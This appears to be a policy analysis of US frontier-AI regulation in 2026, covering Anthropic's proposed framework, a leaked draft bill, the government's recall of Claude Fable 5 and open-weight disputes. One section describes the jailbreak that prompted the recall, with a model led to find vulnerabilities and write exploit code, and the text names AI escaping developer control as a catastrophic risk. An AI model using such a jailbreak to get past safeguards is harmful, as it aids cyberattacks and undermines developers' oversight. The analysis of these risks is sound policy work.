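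Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Until 2026 it had asked mainly for transparency, but eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Amodei explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless requirements and missed the main risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where rules that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Amodei thought the risks had become definite with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He argued that the government should now regulate frontier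 models roughly as it regulates cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A training run of that size costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the compute threshold alone would cover many modest-sized companies. Most exemptions would come from the financial tests. A challenger that had spent $160 million on training and earned $50 million would have some duties under California's law but none under this framework.

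Anthropic's earlier suggestions were stricter on revenue and looser on compute. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which Anthropic published in 2025, suggested a revenue cut-off of about $100 million. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that year, it called California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations acceptable but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results when they released a more capable model, and publish an overall risk report every six months. An outside evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the developer's most capable models, then publish a review of the report, including whether it agreed. Because developers might look for a lenient evaluator,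 the framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign some of them at random.

On blocking, Anthropic offers a menu of options. In the main one, a government agency could act if

- the developer hadn't completed the required reports or evaluations,
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest,
- the evaluator had too little time or access, or
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

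The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from thieves and from their own staff, and test those defences regularly. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

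The framework is looser than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, whereas the framework does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The agency would step in when something was missing or wrong. Legislators could turn the framework into an approval regime, and Amodei leans towards this in his essay, writing that regulators should block models that do not meet high safety standards.

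### The "DMV for AI"

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. They came in August 2026 on the *All-In* podcast, where the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei, and Sacks, a co-host, repeated his own charge of regulatory capture. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He added that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

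Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

Amodei's post answers the charge about competition, but it makes Sacks's point about China harder to dismiss, because the companies Amodei wants to slow are the ones that keep America ahead. A rule that exempted every startup and delayed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by six months would be a poor way to achieve regulatory capture, but it would still shrink America's lead over China.

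Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, but labelling doesn't delay a release. A better example is China's requirement, in force since August 2023, that many public chatbots pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These reviews mostly concern political content, and Chinese labs have kept releasing models quickly despite them. So Sacks is wrong if he means that China lets companies launch whatever they like, but he is probably right that China would not copy an American testing regime.

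By August, AI developers faced government limits on releases even without a testing law. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described in May how Mythos had led officials to revive the pre-release reviews they once mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A law with published criteria could be quicker and fairer than the current process, even if it were slower than having no review.

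### Who pays for testing

If outside evaluation and the staff to support it cost every covered developer a hypothetical $30 million a year, a company that had just passed $500 million in annual revenue would spend 6 per cent of its revenue on them. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. It would spend less than 0.05 per cent, so the smaller company's share would be about 130 times as large.

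The critics therefore have a point that Amodei's post doesn't answer. The exemption protects companies while they are too small to threaten Anthropic, and ends around when they begin to compete with it. A company might hold back sales to stay under the exemption's limit, although few investors would want it to. But the cost would quickly shrink as a share of revenue if the company grew, since the same $30 million is less than 1 per cent of $3.5 billion.

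How the law raises the money matters more than the total. The framework suggests that government or a common industry fund could pay for evaluators. If companies contributed 0.1 per cent of revenue to such a fund, Anthropic would pay $65 million a year and the challenger $500,000. Each company would still need its own compliance staff, but large labs would lose most of their advantage. A lab that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would prefer a flat fee and a low revenue threshold, and the June framework proposes neither.

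### How much a delay costs

Delay hurts companies more in AI than in most regulated industries because models go out of date so fast. If a lab replaces its best model every four months and testing takes one month, each model loses a quarter of its time as the lab's best. A drug with twelve years of patent protection left would lose 0.7 per cent of that time to the same delay.

Testing delays accumulate only if they hold up work on the next model. If a lab trains its next model while evaluators examine the last one, every release is a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the lab can't start on the next model until the last one is on sale, the delays add up, and in two years it releases fewer than five models instead of six. Labs mostly overlap their projects, so the first case is closer to reality. But a late release can still slow later models, because labs need revenue from one model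 to buy chips for the next, and they learn from customers.

A lab can use an unreleased model in its own research, and the government can ask for early access. A month of testing before release would therefore hurt America's sales and experience more than its technical progress, unless the rule also covered internal use.

Queues are another matter. In the simplest textbook model, with one testing office and submissions arriving at random, the average time from submission to decision is

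1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

If ten covered developers each submitted three models a year, the testing office would receive an average of 2.5 a month. An office that could test three models a month would take two months on average to reach a decision. If it could test four, the average would fall to 20 days, and if it could test only 2.6, it would rise to ten months. The queues Sacks describes are therefore a real danger, but understaffing would cause them. One extra team of testers might remove most of the wait, if Congress paid for it. Having several competing evaluators would also shorten the queue, at the risk that labs would choose the easiest one.

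### Lessons from drugs

The best-known evidence that approval regimes hold back innovation comes from US drug regulation. From 1938, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but it could normally start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs also worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling them.

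Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new compounds reaching the market fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after the 1962 law. He used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all the shortfall to the law. He also looked for evidence that it had kept out useless drugs. If it had, doctors should have adopted new drugs approved after 1962 more readily than earlier ones, but he found little sign of that. He estimated that patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

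Critics have disputed both parts of this argument. The number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, perhaps because chemists had made the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to allow for this by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated less strictly. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain during the 1960s. This suggests that regulation did real damage, but that much of the decline would have happened anyway.

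Peltzman may also have underestimated how many useless drugs there were. When the FDA reviewed products that went on sale between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 out of 3,443 ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients rather than the new compounds he had counted, so the review doesn't refute him. But it casts doubt on how well doctors could tell which drugs worked.

The thalidomide case is awkward for both sides. The FDA kept the drug off the American market using only its power to object under the weaker law of 1938, because a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence. Anthropic's June framework resembles the 1938 law more than the 1962 one, since a model could go on sale unless the agency acted. Peltzman's numbers measure the harm from moving from the 1938 kind of law to the 1962 kind.

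His argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Doctors and patients can learn from experience which drugs work, and a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would harm people who had never used it, and the harm would be too severe to rely on learning from experience.

His point about invisible losses does carry over. An official who approves a dangerous product will face an inquiry, while hardly anyone notices a useful product that arrives late or never. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to move slowly. Amodei evidently sees the problem in medicine. He complains in his essay that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that AI will overload a system designed for slower progress. He doesn't explain how an AI agency would avoid similar delays.

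More funding can speed up government testing, but a rushed test can be worse than a slow one. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. But the fees came with deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

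### Lessons from aircraft

Aviation, Amodei's preferred model, shows the risk of letting manufacturers test their own products. The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work. Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years to get through this system, even though it was a new version of an old design. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found that delegating work to Boeing's employees had created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld important information about the software.

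The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two fatal crashes. Regulators could withdraw an AI model more easily if it runs on the lab's own computers, because the lab can switch it off within hours. A lab can't recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Regulators who can reverse a release quickly have less reason to delay it, at least when the danger would appear gradually.

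Aviation also shows how detailed rules can make products less safe. Certifying new equipment for small private planes became so expensive that many owners flew without modern safety devices. In 2016 the FAA replaced many of its design requirements with general performance standards. Anthropic spent its compliance effort on the wrong rules, which suggests that AI regulation needs similar flexibility. But flexible rules also give a regulator more room to favour some companies over others.

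### The draft bill that leaked

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) presented the draft as a version of the June framework, but the draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

| | June framework | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|
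| Evaluators' qualifications | Government standards, possibly licences | Evaluators register and vouch for themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Public or pooled funding suggested | The lab may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Who can block a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State frontier laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden |
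| Updating the rules | Agency reviews at least yearly who is covered | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

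California uses those numbers only to determine which risks a developer must plan for and report, while the draft would let the government act only if a danger meets them and is also imminent. A threshold that suits planning and reporting can be far too high for an emergency power. A model that had shown it could attack companies might stay on the market because it had not yet put a billion dollars at risk.

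The court procedure would also make it harder to block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, noted that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

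The preemption clause would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. By contrast, in June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, asked for a power to block models that went beyond current law and any existing proposal in Congress.

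The draft also fails the company's own condition for preemption, because it lets evaluators vouch for themselves. The company's framework said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed.

### Too weak or too strong

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. That bill sets standards for evaluators. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it also creates a public register of large developers and requires yearly reports on whether auditors remain independent of the labs. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, warned that under Anthropic's version auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

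Hashim says the FRONTIER Act would also override the three state laws, and safety advocates had already complained about that. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier version of the bill the best federal safety framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state laws so broadly. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI likewise accepts only narrow preemption in exchange for a strong federal law, and insists that the government approve any private evaluators and keep the authority to act if they fail.

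Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his reply at length and disputes it point by point. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. He said the company would rewrite the preemption clause to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit state regulation.

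Cimino defended the court procedure. He argued that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that workplace accidents are ordinary risks, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He pointed out that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He is right that the order matters most. If the government blocks a model by mistake, the company can recover a few weeks of lost sales, or the law could compensate it, but the harm from an epidemic can't be reversed or compensated. The June framework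 had listed a temporary remedy of this kind among its options.

Anthropic had reason to fear government power, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Mowshowitz thinks this fear shaped the draft and the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. If he is right, the draft is evidence that Anthropic was protecting itself from its regulator. A company trying to keep out competitors would be unlikely to ask for rules that are so hard to enforce.

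Cimino conceded the most on the risk thresholds. He said they came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz agreed that they had always been a compromise, but argued that the political balance had changed now that people had seen real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Free-market critics share Miller's concern that compliance costs favour large firms. They also expect any federal testing system to grow and to tempt politicians to misuse it. Platformer reported fears that officials would use licensing to censor models they considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

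The leaked draft addresses several of these objections. A judge would have to agree before the government could block a model, Commerce could not invent new standards, and Cimino says that common-law liability, which Sacks prefers to approval, would survive. The draft does much less about cost. Labs would pay their own evaluators, so the expense would be relatively heavier for a challenger that crossed the threshold, a problem that pooled funding could have removed.

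In December 2026, Amodei disowned parts of the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read it, and that he said his team had exceeded its task and made the preemption language too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement that the draft represented that position. He plans to join the lobbying himself in the coming months.

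## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Congress has passed no testing law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic take two models off the market, and it then held back one of OpenAI's. These cases are the closest thing yet to a real test of how much harm government control over releases does, though an imperfect one because officials were improvising the procedure.

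### From a voluntary programme to a recall

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes is longer than a product cycle. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the design but thought the programme should have been mandatory.

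A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

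At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

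On the same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. A week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

### How export law reached a chatbot

Export control law covers both physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Showing such information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. It had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

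According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain it.

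The legal case for using these powers on Fable was weak. Customers send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, and the model's parameters never leave those computers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. Commerce also applied the military intelligence rule to all foreigners, although the rule concerns particular countries.

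In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still found the legal basis plausible, because a model's answers might themselves be the information someone needs for a cyberattack. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

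Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. If users could trick Fable into helping with cyberattacks, an American criminal could do it as easily as a Russian spy. But export law deals with foreigners, so the order left Americans free to use the model. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

### Licensing in practice

The executive order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, explains his reasoning at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the administration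 now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary. Conner responds that the company had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so any later request carried an implicit threat.

He is right about how the system works, but his claim that the administration contradicted its own order is only half true. The clause says that the order itself creates no licensing power. It doesn't stop Commerce from using its powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. Much of the press misread the order, as did any developer who read it on 2 June and felt safe from licensing.

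People with very different politics reached the same conclusion as Conner. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, from the free-market camp, predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory pre-approval. He wrote in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right.

June's arrangement met the definition of an approval regime, since OpenAI could not release GPT-5.6 to the public until the government stopped objecting. But it lacked most of what makes such regimes tolerable in other industries. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants and roughly how long a decision will take, while OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no date by which the government had to answer.

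The White House said it had finalised its framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers game it and attackers learn from it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping those tests classified but publishing a simple threshold of computation or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

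### What the restrictions cost

Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, and most of OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for GPT-5.6. If a lab replaces its best model every four months, Anthropic lost about a sixth of Fable's time as its best model, and OpenAI lost a tenth of GPT-5.6's.

Anthropic's lost revenue is unknown, but it was at most about $3.4 billion, which is 19 days of sales at the $65 billion a year the company was earning by August. Most of that was not at risk, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. If, hypothetically, Fable would have brought in a fifth of sales and three-quarters of its users switched to an older Claude model, the loss would be about $170 million, or less than 0.3 per cent of a year's revenue. A startup whose only product was built on Fable could have lost a far larger share of its revenue.

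Some of the people who lost access were on America's side. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. It also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, who, Rozenshtein observed, might have been the people needed to fix the fault. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own case, writing that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

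The order made no exception for allies, including Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In July a parliamentary committee cited the restrictions as evidence that a foreign power could cut British scientists off from key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

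The Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent review of how losing frontier models would affect Britain's economy and security. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from August, names the June order as the trigger. In September the government had a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty, meaning more national control over the AI systems Britain relies on (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). The situation improved somewhat in October, when the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

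Other allies drew the same lesson. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days after the order that it showed the danger of "overreliance on certain models". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) mentions the European Union's drive for technological sovereignty in the same context, but the EU launched that drive at the start of June, before Commerce acted. Allies were already uneasy about depending on American technology, so the order does not fully explain what they have spent since. Their reviews and plans are not lost sales, but they suggest that a ban of less than three weeks can affect foreign governments' decisions for years.

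Claims of wider damage to innovation are still forecasts. The risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such restrictions could slow American development and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The worry is reasonable, because a foreign customer who loses an American model without warning has a new reason to keep a Chinese one as a backup. But a few weeks' delay to two products is too small to show up in any measure of national progress.

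### Disputed gains in security

Whether the order made anyone safer depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described a much more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including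 its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If those results are right, the recall improved security very little. An attacker who lost Fable on 12 June could have switched to Kimi the same evening, and Commerce had no power to shut Kimi off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the jailbreak harmless, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. The government has published neither the report nor its own analysis.

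The government did get changes from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and says that it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider

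- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and
- how easily others could find it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first of these.

The common scale may be the most useful result, because it could keep officials from treating every jailbreak as an emergency. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over any jailbreak would soon have none left on the market. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the June order still inconveniences customers slightly.

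### Did the company's warnings invite it?

Some critics think Anthropic brought the withdrawal on itself. Its April announcement of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities started the process that led to the executive order, and Amodei's essay on blocking dangerous models came out days before the Commerce letter. Officials had heard for months that such models could be catastrophic, so they might well have panicked at the first reported jailbreak.

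Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, two free-market critics of Anthropic's regulatory strategy, said the episode was "no surprise". R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) also quotes them calling the government's action "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" and predicting that companies would delay new models for fear of similar orders. Their position is more consistent than that of Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of wanting to require government permission for new models and then defended the government when it imposed that requirement.

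The charge has some merit. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the June executive order, which is better evidence of influence than anything in the state-law cases. But that work concerned the voluntary programme. Anthropic did not ask for the export order, objected to it publicly and was the first company it harmed, so the order is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to raise its rivals' costs.

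OpenAI had spent the previous year opposing mandatory approval, but the government restricted its GPT-5.6 model anyway. This only partly answers whether Washington was singling Anthropic out, though Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw it as the answer. Commerce forced a recall of Anthropic's models after their release, while OpenAI got a request beforehand, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Hostility may explain why officials were rougher with Anthropic, but not why they also held back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI described as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity.

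The models' abilities would probably have led the government to intervene eventually, whatever Anthropic said. Its warnings made that happen earlier. If Anthropic had kept quiet about what Mythos Preview could do, officials might have learned it from a cyberattack, and they would then have been unlikely to act more calmly than they did.

Safety advocates mostly blame the lack of a law. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the June order "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the order as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), even some in the technology industry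 began to miss Biden-style regulation.

A good statute would probably have prevented the recall. Under Anthropic's June framework, for example, a jailbreak that added nothing to what older models could do would not by itself have been grounds for blocking Fable. It is less clear whether a statute would have prevented the GPT-5.6 delay. Under almost any testing law, officials would have wanted some time with a model that strong, and 12 days is short by the standards of regulators. But with a statute, OpenAI could have known in advance how long to expect. Two rushed interventions in one month don't show which problems come from government control itself and which come from doing it badly, so they support neither Sacks's prediction of endless queues nor the advocates' hope that a well-designed system would be quick.

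A testing law alone would also not be enough, because Commerce would keep its export powers and an official in a hurry could send another letter instead of following the new procedure. Conner therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whichever law it uses.

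## Warnings about open-weight models

Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 because Fable and Mythos ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model could not have obeyed, because it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Amodei was already worried about this in 2023, when he told senators that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path". Miller quotes that remark in the Washington Examiner as evidence that Anthropic wants to restrict such models. He also quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who paraphrased Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

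### Has either company asked for a ban?

The dispute became urgent on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. Lawfare reported that one independent index of model quality ranked it third in the world and another second. Trump administration officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

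Other technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but did so that weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic was not among them.

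Amodei explained why in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the danger, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. He admitted that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

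OpenAI has been vaguer. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a "coherent national framework" for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the company has not explained how the framework would work, so it is not yet clear whether an open-weight model could comply with it. OpenAI has published its own open-weight model, so it has some reason to want a framework that allows such models.

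So neither company has publicly proposed a ban, but it is harder to establish what they ask for in private. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that leading labs "or their allies" bring officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and names no company, and "allies" could mean almost anyone. The New York Times account names OpenAI and Anthropic and relies on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. But it describes the companies as seeking restrictions on Chinese rivals, and Amodei openly wants some of those. The two companies may have gone further in private than in public, but the evidence so far would also fit lobbying about distillation that officials and competitors interpreted as a push for a ban.

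The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry".

### Complaints about distillation

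Labs routinely distil their own models, training a smaller model on a large one's answers. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but complains that competitors use it to acquire another lab's capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" (AM 920 The Answer's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation attack it knew of. OpenAI has given similar warnings.

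The administration took up the complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised a crackdown in April, and in July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, doubted that Moonshot had had time. Because of the June recall, the public could use Fable for only about 18 days before K3 came out. That might be long enough to gather answers for the last stages of training, but K3's general abilities must have come from somewhere else. (Older Claude models are one possibility.)

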